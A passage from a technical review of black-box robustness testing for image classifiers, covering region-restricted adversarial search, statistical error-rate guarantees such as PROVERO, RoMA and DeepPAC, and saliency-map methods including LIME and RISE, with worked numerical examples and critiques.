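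The second step takes fewer queries when the region is smaller. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 blocks of this size, and trying both directions on every block takes 512 queries. If the object covers a quarter of the blocks, searching only those takes 128. A background region of the same size would save as many queries in this step, though perhaps not in the attack as a whole.

Dai and colleagues mainly wanted to make the changes harder to see. Square Attack's stripes cover the whole picture, including smooth areas such as sky, where people notice them easily. They therefore ran Square Attack and another global search, Parsimonious Attack, both as usual and restricted to the same object regions. They report that the restriction made the changes much less visible and lowered the success rate slightly. The restricted versions are a useful control because they separate the effect of the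 region from that of the subdivision. To tell whether the object itself matters, a tester would also need to run the attacks in an equally large region elsewhere in the image.

### Regions from a surrogate model

A tester who has a surrogate model can compute which parts of the picture the surrogate relies on. *Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) does this with Grad-CAM, a method for explaining a convolutional network's output. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of coarse maps, each showing where some learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the score of a class depends on each map, adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map shows where in the picture the evidence for that class is, and a threshold turns the map into a region.

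This works only if the tested classifier relies on similar parts of the image to the surrogate. Xiang and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps from VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 that overlap considerably. They attribute the overlap to the object being in the same place for every network. If that is right, a surrogate can help find a useful region even when it is a poor source of adversarial examples.

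Before searching, their attack also uses the surrogate to alter only the chosen region with a white-box attack, then submits the result to the tested classifier. If the classifier still answers correctly, a query-based search continues from the altered image. Xiang and colleagues report that their attacks are 1.68 to 5.16 times as query-efficient as earlier black-box attacks.

Not all of this saving can be credited to the region, because starting from an image already altered using a surrogate can save many queries by itself, as the methods discussed earlier showed. To isolate the region's effect, a tester would compare two searches that start from the same altered image, one confined to the region and one free to change every pixel. A search confined to the region but starting from the original image would show the region's effect without the surrogate.

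*Saliency Attack* and *Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks* use regions that might not suit the tested classifier. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) describes how to make a saliency map for the classifier itself by submitting queries and estimating the gradient from its outputs. Using these maps raised attack success rates by 1.4% on average. The gain is small, and a tester who pays for queries would have to weigh it against the cost of estimating the map.

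Other ways of dividing an image need no second network. Wu and colleagues also describe superpixels, clusters of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A search could change one superpixel at a time, as Square Attack changes one square at a time. Superpixels follow the edges of objects, but their irregular shapes may be a disadvantage on convolutional networks, where compact squares did better than rectangles of equal area. A fair comparison of the two searches would use changes of the same size and the same number of queries.

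### Does the classifier rely on the chosen regions?

Xiang and colleagues use a photograph of a Siberian husky to illustrate why the object should matter. ResNet-50 classified the photograph correctly with 51.82% confidence, which rose to 66.04% when the background was removed. When only the background remained, the top prediction was "sulphur-crested cockatoo" and confidence in the husky fell to 0.26%. As expected, the correct classification of this one photograph depended on the dog. This does not show that small changes to the background are harmless, because an attack can add misleading evidence where there was none, whereas removing the background takes evidence away.

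The frame attacks of Croce and colleagues show that the background can affect classification. They succeeded on most images by changing only the border, which rarely contains much of the object. The frames could take any colour, so the result may not extend to faint changes.

Choosing a region beforehand may also save few queries on undefended networks with a large perturbation budget, because Square Attack typically needs so few there. It could save more in targeted attacks and at small budgets, where random searches take much longer.

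The most informative experiment would run the same search with the same budget in the chosen region, in a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image, and in the whole image. If the search needs fewer queries in the chosen region than in the other region, the classifier probably relies on the chosen region. If it needs fewer queries in both regions than in the whole image, part of the saving comes from the smaller search space. Like any comparison of query counts, the experiment should also report failures.

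Restricting the search to one region can make a classifier seem more robust than it is, even when the region is well chosen. A search of the whole image can also find every adversarial example in the region, so the nearest one in the region can never be closer than the nearest one overall. In the linear example at the start of this section, the worst change to the whole image causes an error at a distance of ε/2, while the worst change to the central quarter needs 2ε/3. A test of the centre finds an error with a third of the queries but overestimates the radius by at least a third. A tester can avoid this by starting in the region and letting the search spread to the rest of the image.

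## Fitting a local model to random samples

The queries in a random search depend on one another, but a tester who draws every change independently from a fixed distribution can make a statistical claim about how common errors are within the budget. The tester can also use the samples to fit a simple model of the classifier around one image and calculate where that model predicts an error. Unlike a substitute classifier, this local surrogate only has to resemble the tested classifier near that image.

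### What 1,000 correct answers show

If a random change within the budget causes an error with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent changes cause no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no error can reject every value of *p* for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 1,000 correct answers, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 0.3%.

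This does not exclude an adversarial example, because the images that cause errors may be too small a share of the neighbourhood for the samples to hit. If each of 784 pixels changes by a random amount between −ε and ε, the chance that every change stays within ε/2 is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶. More than 99.9% of samples change at least one pixel by over 0.99ε. No feasible number of samples would include an image within ε/2 of the original, even though the nearest adversarial example may be within that distance.

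Plain sampling also requires many queries when the error probability has to be very low. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) cites an aviation guideline that limits the probability of the most serious failures to 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. To show that fewer than one change in a billion causes an error, a tester would need about 3 billion queries for a single image.

### Testing a threshold with fewer samples

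*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) defines adversarial density as the share of images within the budget that cause an error. Its tool, PROVERO, only checks whether this density is below a chosen threshold, which can take far fewer samples than estimating the density.

To distinguish a density of at most *a* from one above *b*, with a probability δ of a wrong answer, PROVERO draws

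N = (√(3a) + √(2b))² / (b − a)² · ln(1/δ)

samples. With δ = 0.01, distinguishing 0% from 10% takes 93 samples, while distinguishing 10% from 10.1% takes about 4.6 million. PROVERO therefore starts with wide gaps on either side of the threshold and halves them until one of the tests gives a clear answer. To keep the overall risk at δ, it divides δ among all the tests it might run. In an example with a threshold of 10% and a true density of 30%, it needed 4,246 samples. Estimating the density to the same precision of 0.1 percentage points would have taken over 55 million.

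The proof of PROVERO's error guarantee has a gap at small thresholds. It uses a Chernoff bound to limit the probability that the observed density exceeds the true density by a given amount, but the paper's version of the bound holds only if that amount is no larger than the true density. With a threshold and tolerance of 0.1% each, the first test draws about 16 samples and rejects the classifier after a single error. A classifier with a density of exactly 0.1% should pass with 99% probability, but this test alone would reject it about 1.6% of the time. The bound behind PROVERO's positive answers is valid, so a tester can still rely on a finding that the density is low.

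Baluta and colleagues also searched for the largest budget at which the density stayed below 0.1%, and compared it with the smallest changes found by white-box attacks. Over 25 images per network, the average correlation was 0.858 with PGD and 0.844 with the attack of Carlini and Wagner, but it varied considerably, and for Inception-v3 it was only 0.58 and 0.49. They suggest using this budget to compare the robustness of two networks. But they computed each correlation across images within one network, which does not show that the budget ranks networks correctly. A high correlation also does not show how much larger the budget is than the true radius.

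Randomised smoothing is a defence that adds noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the classifier gives them most often. Its success depends more on the density of errors around the image than on the distance to the nearest one. It can tolerate a single adversarial example very close to the image, but it fails if errors fill most of the neighbourhood, even if the nearest one is farther away.

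### Multilevel splitting for rare errors

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate very small error probabilities with multilevel splitting, a method from the study of rare events. It raises the classifier's margin in stages towards zero, where errors begin. With the settings from their main experiments, it works like this:

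1. Draw 10,000 random changes and compute the margin for each.
2. Set a level that the highest 10% of the margins reach.
3. Discard the images below the level, and replace them with copies of the images above it.
4. Move each image by 1,000 small random steps, undoing any step that leaves the budget or takes the margin below the level.
5. Return to step 2 with the new images, until the level reaches zero.

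The method multiplies its estimate by 0.1 for each level that 10% of the images reach. If 30% of the images cause an error after four such levels, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 0.003%. The images that reach zero are adversarial examples. If no errors exist, the level never reaches zero, so the method stops and returns a probability of zero once its estimate falls below a chosen cut-off. In one experiment the cut-off was *e*⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

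Webb and colleagues first tried multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 questions about the network and shown that violations existed for 172. Multilevel splitting found violations in all 172, while plain sampling missed eight, even with 10 billion samples per question. On image classifiers, the two methods agreed wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to measure. The largest classifier was a DenseNet with about 2 million parameters, for which splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and plain sampling took about an hour.

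The method still needs 10 million queries per level to move 10,000 images by 1,000 steps each. For the 784-pixel linear classifier from the first section, the error probability under coin flips is below 10⁻⁴², so splitting would need at least 42 levels and about 400 million queries. The pixel-by-pixel random search found an adversarial example for the same classifier in about 590 queries, so measuring how rare errors are can take far more queries than finding one.

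The estimate can also be too low if the random steps miss a group of errors. If two groups of high-margin images lie far apart, all the surviving copies may end up in one of them. Webb and colleagues state that their measure may be unsuitable when someone is deliberately looking for errors, because the adversarial examples may occupy a set whose probability is below the cut-off or even zero.

### Extrapolating from a normal curve

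RoMA, the method of Levy and Katz, randomly changes an image and records the highest probability that the classifier gives to any wrong class. It needs only about 1,000 samples per image because it assumes a shape for the distribution of these scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation determine how often they exceed a threshold, even if no sampled score exceeded it.

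In the paper's example, 10,000 changes to one CIFAR-10 image gave scores with a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold was 0.6, which Levy and Katz put 1.741 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal curve, 95.91% of scores fall below that point, so the robustness score is 95.91%. (The rounded mean and standard deviation give 1.71 and 95.7%.)

This figure counts an error only if the network gives a wrong class a probability above 60%. Levy and Katz argue that a safety-critical system would warn its operator when confidence is lower. A wrong class with a probability above 50% always beats the correct one, and under the same normal curve, this happens for about 49% of the random changes. If every wrong label counted, as in the other tests so far, the robustness score for this image would be at most 51%.

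The scores were normally distributed for only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the others, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score *x* with (*x*^λ − 1)/λ, with λ chosen to make the result as close to normal as possible. It then tests the transformed scores for normality with the Anderson-Darling test, which gives extra weight to extreme values, and returns no result if they fail. With a budget of 0.04, RoMA gave a result for 90.48% of the images. The average error probability was 2.888% for cats and 0.610% for trucks, so a single average for the whole classifier would hide a large difference.

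The Anderson-Darling test, which Levy and Katz consider the reason their results are sound, can only check the part of the distribution that the samples cover. Suppose one random change in 2,000 triggers a confident error, while all other scores follow a normal curve far below the threshold. A set of 1,000 samples has a 61% chance of containing none of these errors. The scores would then look normal, and RoMA might report an error probability of one in a billion.

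The normal assumption has some justification for small changes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that such changes alter the margin by roughly a sum of many small contributions, one per pixel, and that such sums tend towards a normal distribution. If the margin has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the error probability is the share of a standard normal distribution above −μ/σ. They propose correcting this estimate with multilevel splitting, because it becomes unreliable for very rare errors. The normal approximation can be inaccurate even for an exact sum of independent terms. For the 784-pixel classifier under coin flips, an error lies 14 standard deviations from the mean, and the normal curve overstates its probability by a factor of about fifty.

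*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems with RoMA. Before any testing, a public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances. The developer would then run RoMA on randomly chosen images of one category, average the results, and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the difference between this average and the true one. It is sensible to separate the choice of acceptable risk from the testing, since how much risk to accept is not a statistical question.

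The evidence does not yet support certificates at the level Levy and Perl propose. They report that RoMA's estimates for small collision-avoidance networks differed by less than 1% from exact results, but this is little evidence of its accuracy for probabilities near 10⁻⁹. Their main example is a pedestrian detector for automatic braking with a limit of 10⁻⁹, but they only describe the procedure and don't measure a real system. Even if RoMA's result for each image were exact, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images to bound an average to within 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence. They explicitly exclude deliberate attacks from the certificate's coverage.

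### DeepPAC's local surrogate

A count of errors doesn't show how close the classifier came to making one, or in which direction the scores were moving. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses this information to fit a local surrogate. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": a result holds with a stated confidence for all but a stated share of cases. The paper's tool, DeepPAC, samples the neighbourhood of an image, fits a linear function to the scores and checks the function at its worst point. LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, also fits a simple model to altered copies of one input.

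For an image with correct label ℓ, DeepPAC computes a score difference for each wrong class *i*:

Δᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) − f_ℓ(x)

where *f* gives the classifier's scores. The classifier is correct as long as all the score differences are negative. The largest of them is the margin when the scores are logits. DeepPAC approximates each one by an affine function, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of the *m* input values:

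Δ̃ᵢ(x) = cᵢ,₀ + cᵢ,₁x₁ + … + cᵢ,ₘxₘ

An affine function is a reasonable choice because most neural networks behave almost linearly in a small enough neighbourhood. To find the coefficients, DeepPAC solves a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear:

minimise λ, subject to −λ ≤ Δ̃ᵢ(x) − Δᵢ(x) ≤ λ for every sampled image x and every wrong class i

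The coefficients must also stay within fixed limits. The solution gives the narrowest band around the surrogate, with half-width λ, that contains the true score differences of all the samples. The paper calls λ the margin, but λ measures how poorly the surrogate fits, not how close the classifier is to an error.

The band may not contain the score differences of images outside the sample. A theorem from control engineering limits how often this happens. To claim that at most a share *q* of the neighbourhood lies outside the band, with a probability of at most β that the claim is false, DeepPAC needs

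K ≥ (2/q) · (ln(1/β) + v)

samples, where *v* is the number of unknowns in the linear programme, including λ. More unknowns require more samples because a flexible surrogate can fit its own samples closely without fitting the rest of the neighbourhood.

The robustness check needs no further search. An affine function reaches its maximum over an L∞ neighbourhood at the corner where every value with a positive coefficient is as high as possible and every other value is as low as possible. DeepPAC computes the function's value at this corner for each wrong class and adds λ. If all the results are negative, the image passes. The tester can also submit the corner images to the classifier, since any of them may be an adversarial example.

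### A network with two inputs

Li and colleagues illustrate the method on a small network with two inputs and two classes. The original input is (0, 0), and each value can change by up to 1, so the neighbourhood is a square. The linear programme has four unknowns (three coefficients and λ). With *q* = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the formula gives 200 × (6.908 + 4), or 2,182 samples after rounding up.

The resulting surrogate is

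Δ̃(x) = −22.4051 + 2.800x₁ − 9.095x₂

with λ = 9.821. The coefficient of x₁ is positive and that of x₂ is negative, so the worst corner is (1, −1). There the surrogate gives −22.4051 + 2.800 + 9.095 = −10.51. Adding λ brings this to −0.69, which is still negative, so the input passes.

The check passes only narrowly because λ is large. The network is noticeably curved within this square, so no affine function fits it closely. With a slightly larger λ, the check would have failed even if the network made no errors in the square. A failed check is therefore inconclusive unless the network makes an error on one of the corner images.

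The claim also leaves out up to 1% of the square, so the network could still be wrong in a small square with sides of 0.2 at the worst corner. Li and colleagues plot the edge that includes this corner and mark in red where the true score difference falls outside the band.

### Focused learning and stepwise splitting

Full-size images make the linear programme too large. For an MNIST digit, with 784 pixels and nine wrong classes, the programme has 785 × 9 coefficients plus λ, or 7,066 unknowns. With *q* = 0.01 and β = 0.001, DeepPAC would need about 1.4 million samples. Li and colleagues ran out of memory even with *q* = 0.4.

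They therefore fit a separate surrogate for each wrong class in two phases, which they call focused learning. In the first phase, they estimate all the coefficients from a moderate number of samples, such as 2,000. In the second, they hold the small coefficients fixed and refit only the largest ones on new samples. According to the formula, 8,000 new samples are enough to refit 32 coefficients with the same *q* and β.

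Finally, DeepPAC keeps all the coefficients fixed and computes a common λ from another fresh set of samples. Since λ is now the only unknown, 1,582 samples are enough for the statistical claim, however large the image is. The number of samples in the earlier phases affects only how well the surrogate fits. A poor fit leads to a larger λ and usually to a smaller estimated radius, but it does not invalidate the claim.

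A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, too many even for the first phase. DeepPAC handles ImageNet photographs by stepwise splitting:

1. Divide the photograph into a 32 by 32 grid of cells, each 7 by 7 pixels.
2. Fit a surrogate in which all the pixels in a cell share one coefficient per colour.
3. Rank the cells by √(c_R² + c_G² + c_B²), where the three terms are the coefficients for red, green and blue.
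4. Fix the coefficients of the lower-ranked cells, and split each of the most significant quarter into four smaller cells.
5. Draw new samples and fit the coefficients of the smaller cells, then return to step 3.

The first surrogate has 3,072 colour coefficients instead of 150,528. Li and colleagues use 121,600 samples per photograph. Six rounds use 20,000 each, and the remaining 1,600 are presumably for the final λ.

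Like DeepPAC, Saliency Attack splits promising blocks, but DeepPAC changes all the pixels at random and estimates their effects together. DeepPAC can miss fine detail because two neighbouring pixels with strong but opposite effects cancel out within a cell. If that cell falls outside the top quarter, DeepPAC never separates the two pixels. λ can reflect the resulting misfit, but only to the extent that it appears in the random samples.

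ImageNet has a thousand classes, so fitting a surrogate for each wrong class would take 999 surrogates. For their ImageNet experiments, Li and colleagues instead fitted one surrogate to the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. This was faster, but the highest-scoring wrong class can change from one sample to the next, which makes the difference less linear and the surrogate less accurate.

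### Comparison with PROVERO, ERAN and PGD

Nobody knows the exact robustness radius of a large network, so Li and colleagues used ERAN to compute a lower bound and PGD to find an upper bound. ERAN is a white-box verification tool that computes a range guaranteed to contain the network's possible outputs. They then searched for the largest radius at which DeepPAC and PROVERO still passed each image, with an allowed share of 1% and a risk of 0.1%.

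On 12 MNIST networks, DeepPAC's radius mostly lay between the two bounds. PROVERO's radius was far larger. In most cases it exceeded 100/255, which was above the distance at which PGD had found an adversarial example. Results on three CIFAR-10 networks were similar. The share of images that PROVERO passed hardly fell as the perturbation budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255, and it was higher than the share on which PGD found no adversarial example. ERAN could rarely prove robustness at 4/255 or above.

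PROVERO tests whether errors are rare, not whether they are absent, so its answers were not necessarily wrong. The two criteria can give very different radii. The 784-pixel linear classifier has a true radius of ε/2, but if each pixel changes by a random amount between −*r* and *r*, and pixels never reach black or white, errors affect 1% of samples only when *r* is about 10.4ε. A test for an error density of 1% would therefore give a radius about 21 times too large. DeepPAC's surrogate would match this classifier exactly, with λ = 0, and the corner check would give ε/2.

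That classifier is the ideal case for an affine surrogate, and the results on real networks are less conclusive. A radius between the bounds of ERAN and PGD can still be far from the true radius if the bounds are far apart. DeepPAC's radius was also outside the bounds in some cases, so it is best read as an estimate that may be too high or too low.

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues tested two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with a budget of 4/255. With a choice of ten classes, 30 of 50 photographs passed for one network and 29 for the other, and the test took about 29 minutes per photograph. PGD found one adversarial example for each network, so about 20 photographs per network did not pass but had no known adversarial example. With all 1,000 classes and the single surrogate, only 10 and 6 photographs passed. PROVERO had needed over 700,000 samples per photograph on VGG-16 and VGG-19,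 about six times as many as DeepPAC used here, though the networks and tests differed.

The number of samples mattered little on CIFAR-10. Reducing the first phase from 20,000 samples to 5,000 lowered the estimated radius by at most 3/255 in the five images shown. Changing the allowed share or the risk by a factor of ten or more shifted the radius by at most 1/255. This suggests that the surrogate fits most samples about equally well, but these comparisons do not test how well it fits near the corners.

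Li and colleagues also tested Baidu's online image recognition service on a photograph of a dandelion, with a budget of 5/255 and 49,600 queries. The photograph failed the check, and the surrogate's worst corner was a real adversarial example that changed the service's top label from "dandelion" to "sky". The experiment shows that a local surrogate can locate an error in a classifier the tester knows nothing about. For finding a single error, however, this method took many more queries than the random searches described earlier.

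### Why the guarantee stops short of the worst case

Li and colleagues prove that if an image passes DeepPAC's check, then with the stated confidence the classifier misclassifies at most a fraction *q* of the image's neighbourhood. PROVERO gives the same kind of guarantee. DeepPAC's radius is closer to the true radius than PROVERO's because DeepPAC evaluates the surrogate at the worst corner, but the statistical guarantee does not cover that corner.

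Random samples of a large image are far from the worst corner. In the 784-pixel classifier, random changes of up to ε per pixel typically move the total by about 16ε*m*, while the worst corner moves it by 784ε*m*. The surrogate therefore has to extrapolate about 48 times as far as a typical sample reaches in that direction.

One extra ReLU unit can make this extrapolation fail. Suppose the total starts at 1,000ε*m*, so that even the worst change leaves it at 216ε*m*. The added unit stays at zero until the total has fallen by 100ε*m*, then subtracts five times any further fall. Fewer than one sample in a billion would activate it, so DeepPAC would almost certainly find a perfect fit with λ = 0 and pass the image, even though the classifier would be wrong at the worst corner. A tester should submit the corner image even when the check passes, because that single query would reveal the error.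 The samples and this query could still miss an adversarial example elsewhere.

### The choice of distribution

Every probability in this section depends on the distribution from which the tester draws the changes. To see how much the distribution matters, suppose half of the linear classifier's weights are +*m* and half are −*m*, and the total now starts at only 50ε*m*. The three distributions below all stay within a budget of ε per pixel.

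| How the pixels change | Typical change in the total | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Each by its own random amount between −ε and ε | 16ε*m* | about 0.1% |
| Each up or down by exactly ε | 28ε*m* | about 4% |
| All by the same random amount | 0 | 0 |

The robustness radius is about 0.064ε in every case. Brightening or darkening the whole image would never produce an error, but brightening or darkening each pixel independently with equal probability would produce one in about 25 samples. Neither test is a better measure of robustness in general. Uniform brightness changes are relevant to a camera in varying light, while independent pixel changes are closer to sensor noise.

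Levy and Perl suggest redefining the range of disturbances if RoMA's scores do not follow a normal distribution, so that the statistical guarantee applies again. The result would be valid for the new disturbances, but perhaps not for those the system will encounter. A certificate for a braking system should cover glare and scratched lenses whether or not the scores are normally distributed. When they are not, plain sampling or multilevel splitting is a better choice, even if it needs more queries.

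The choice of original images matters in the same way when a tester wants a result for the whole classifier. Drawing every pixel value uniformly at random would produce images that look like noise, and errors on them would reveal little about how the classifier handles realistic images. Li, Zhao and colleagues propose generating realistic images with a probabilistic program, a model that builds an example of a given class from random choices about its parts. For each possible limit, they then plot the share of images whose local error probability is below it. The curve distinguishes a classifier with a few very fragile images from one with a small error probability everywhere. An average over all images would hide this difference. The curve's accuracy depends on how closely the program's images resemble those the classifier will receive.

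## How the tests indicate salient regions, and how far to trust them

Many of these tests produce a map of the image as a by-product. LocSearchAdv leaves a set of changed pixels, the SIFT-guided search records which keypoints led to errors, and DeepPAC computes a coefficient for each cell. A part of the image can matter to the classifier in several ways, so a map that correctly shows which parts matter in one way can be wrong about another.

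### Sensitivity, evidence and the object

A region is sensitive if a small change there can alter the label. It contains evidence for a class if removing its content lowers the score of that class. It contains the object if a person would point to it when asked where the object is. In many photographs, roughly the same region meets all three criteria.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a classifier to rely on snow in the background rather than on the animal. They used 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, with snow behind every wolf and none of the huskies. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

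The sensitive region can be in yet another place. Suppose a much simpler classifier multiplies the brightness of three regions by fixed weights, adds the results and answers "wolf" if the total is above 1. For a photograph of a wolf in snow with dark trees behind it, the total is 1.7, so it has to fall by 0.7 before the label changes.

| Region | Brightness | Weight | Change in brightness that alters the label | Effect on the total of painting it black |
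|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.90 | 2 | −0.35 | −1.8 |
| Wolf | 0.50 | 0.2 | none possible | −0.1 |
| Dark trees | 0.05 | −4 | +0.175 | +0.2 |

A robustness test, a removal test and a person would each correctly pick a different region as salient. The robustness test would pick the trees, the most sensitive region, since brightening them by 0.175 is enough to cause an error. Yet the trees contain no evidence for "wolf", and painting them black raises the total slightly. The removal test would pick the snow, which contains nearly all the evidence. The person would pick the wolf because it is the object, although no change to its brightness alone would alter the label.

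Evidence is also harder to interpret when an image contains more of it than the classifier needs. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, distinguish the smallest region sufficient for a confident classification from the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In their photograph of several seals, part of one seal's face was enough for a confidence above 90%. Preventing a confident classification required removing a much larger region, because any remaining seal provided evidence.

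### The gradient saliency map

The usual reference for comparing such maps is the gradient saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, defined for image classifiers. For an image *I*₀, a class *c* and the class's score S_c before the softmax, the value at pixel (*i*, *j*) is

M(i, j) = max over colours k of |∂S_c/∂I(i, j, k)|, computed at I₀

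If the gradient of the class score at a pixel is 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue, the pixel gets a value of 0.7, the largest absolute value of the three. The map ignores the sign, so a high value doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score.

This map measures sensitivity. In the wolf example it ranks the trees first (4), then the snow (2), then the wolf (0.2). Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30% as samples of the background, then used colour to extend both regions. The boxes were wrong for 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, whose training had included object locations. This was a good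 result for a network trained only on labels, and it shows that large gradients and objects often coincide in photographs, though not that they must.

### Did LocSearchAdv find the salient pixels?

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tested whether LocSearchAdv, their greedy search, changes the pixels that the gradient marks as salient. They attacked ImageNet photographs, computed each one's saliency map and measured what share of the changed pixels was among the most salient 10%. The average share was more than 23%. They computed the gradient of the class's probability instead of its score before the softmax, so a pixel could also rank high because it affected a rival class.

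A random set of pixels would have 10% of its members in the top tenth. The search changed about 200 pixels per image, and for 200 independent random pixels the excess is

z = (0.23 − 0.10) / √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 6.1

standard errors. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan concluded that so large an overlap was extremely unlikely to arise by chance, and that the search rediscovers part of the salient region without computing gradients.

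The calculation wrongly assumes that the pixels are independent. LocSearchAdv searches small squares around the pixels it has just changed, so the changed pixels form clusters. If one pixel of a cluster lies in a salient area, its neighbours probably do too. If the 200 pixels carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, z falls to 1.9.

However, clustering alone probably cannot explain the result, because the 23% is an average over many images. In the most extreme case, all the changed pixels of an image would fall either inside the top tenth or outside it. The overlap would then have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points per image, but its average over 100 images would have a standard error of only 3 points, so an excess of 13 points would still be more than four standard errors.

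A shared bias towards the centre is a more serious problem, because averaging over more images does not remove it. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and large gradients may be more common there. The search also slightly favours the interior, because squares near the edges extend beyond the picture. Suppose the central quarter of the image contains three quarters of the changed pixels and three quarters of the most salient tenth, but the two sets are otherwise unrelated. Then 30% of the pixels in the central quarter are among the most salient tenth, compared with 3.3% elsewhere. The expected overlap is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 3.3%, or 23.3%, which would account for the whole result.

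A simple control would be to compare the changed pixels of each photograph with the saliency map of a different photograph. This keeps the clustering and the bias towards the centre. If the overlap with the other photograph's map were 20%, only about 3 percentage points of the original overlap would be specific to the photograph. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared their result only with random pixels.

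Even without these doubts, the overlap is modest. Up to 77% of the changed pixels lay outside the top tenth of the saliency map. A pixel in the top tenth was about 2.7 times as likely to be changed as one outside it. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the search changed about 46 of the roughly 5,000 pixels in the top tenth, fewer than 1%. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan add that the overlap grows when a larger share of the map is included, but it would also grow for randomly chosen pixels, since the whole map contains every pixel.

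The pixels that LocSearchAdv changes were never likely to match the areas of large gradient perfectly, because the gradient describes very small changes to the original image, while LocSearchAdv makes large changes to an image it has already altered. The search also starts from a random tenth of the pixels and may never reach a salient area far from them. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the search does not choose pixels purely at random, but the changed pixels are a poor guide to where the gradient is large.

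### LIME: fitting a model to missing segments

Two black-box methods construct a map of the evidence directly, by hiding parts of the image and recording the score. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, works as follows:

1. Divide the image into segments, usually superpixels.
2. Make altered copies in which a random selection of segments is grey. Describe each copy by a list *z′* with a 1 for every visible segment and a 0 for every grey one.
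3. Submit each copy *z* to the classifier and record f(z), the probability of the class in question.
4. Fit a linear model g(z′) = w · z′ to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance from the original image *x*, σ controls how quickly the weight declines with distance, and Ω limits the model to a fixed number of segments, such as ten. The coefficients *w* are the map. A segment with a large positive coefficient contains evidence for the class.

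The weights can fall steeply as more segments are hidden. A common choice for D is the cosine distance between the lists of ones and zeros, with σ = 0.25. A copy with half its segments visible then has a weight of about 0.25, and one with a tenth visible has a weight of about 0.0006. LIME's map therefore mainly describes what happens when a moderate part of the picture is missing. DeepPAC also fits a linear model, but its samples remove nothing from the picture, so its coefficients measure sensitivity.

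LIME can only find evidence that coincides with its segments. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs as "retro", where no single segment is responsible for the label. The results also depend on the segmentation algorithm. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines the choice of algorithm for scanned documents, where areas of similar colour need not correspond to meaningful parts of the page.

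Ribeiro and colleagues used the wolf classifier to test whether such maps help people. They showed 27 participants ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 participants trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME's maps, which highlighted the snow, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The researchers could tell that the maps were right because they knew what the classifier relied on, which is rarely possible with an ordinary network.

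### RISE on a four-cell image

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid segments. Their method multiplies the image *I* by random masks M₁, …, M_N, which keep some parts and darken the rest, and submits the results. The value of a pixel λ is

S(λ) = (1 / (E[M] · N)) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel and E[M] is the average share of the image that a mask keeps. With masks of ones and zeros, this estimates the average score over the masks that keep the pixel, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

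For example, an image might have four cells, A to D. The classifier's score for the class is 0.1, plus 0.6 if A is visible and 0.2 if B is visible, while C and D have no effect. Each of the following four masks keeps two of the four cells, so E[M] is 0.5.

| Visible cells | Score | Adds to |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.9 | A and B |
| A, C | 0.7 | A and C |
| B, D | 0.3 | B and D |
| C, D | 0.1 | C and D |

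Dividing each cell's sum by 0.5 × 4 = 2 gives 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.2 for D. The map ranks A and B correctly. Neither C nor D matters, but C seems twice as important as D because it happened to appear with A, while D appeared with B. Adding the two missing pairs, A with D (0.7) and B with C (0.3), gives C and D the same value, 0.37. Over all 16 possible masks, the values are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5.

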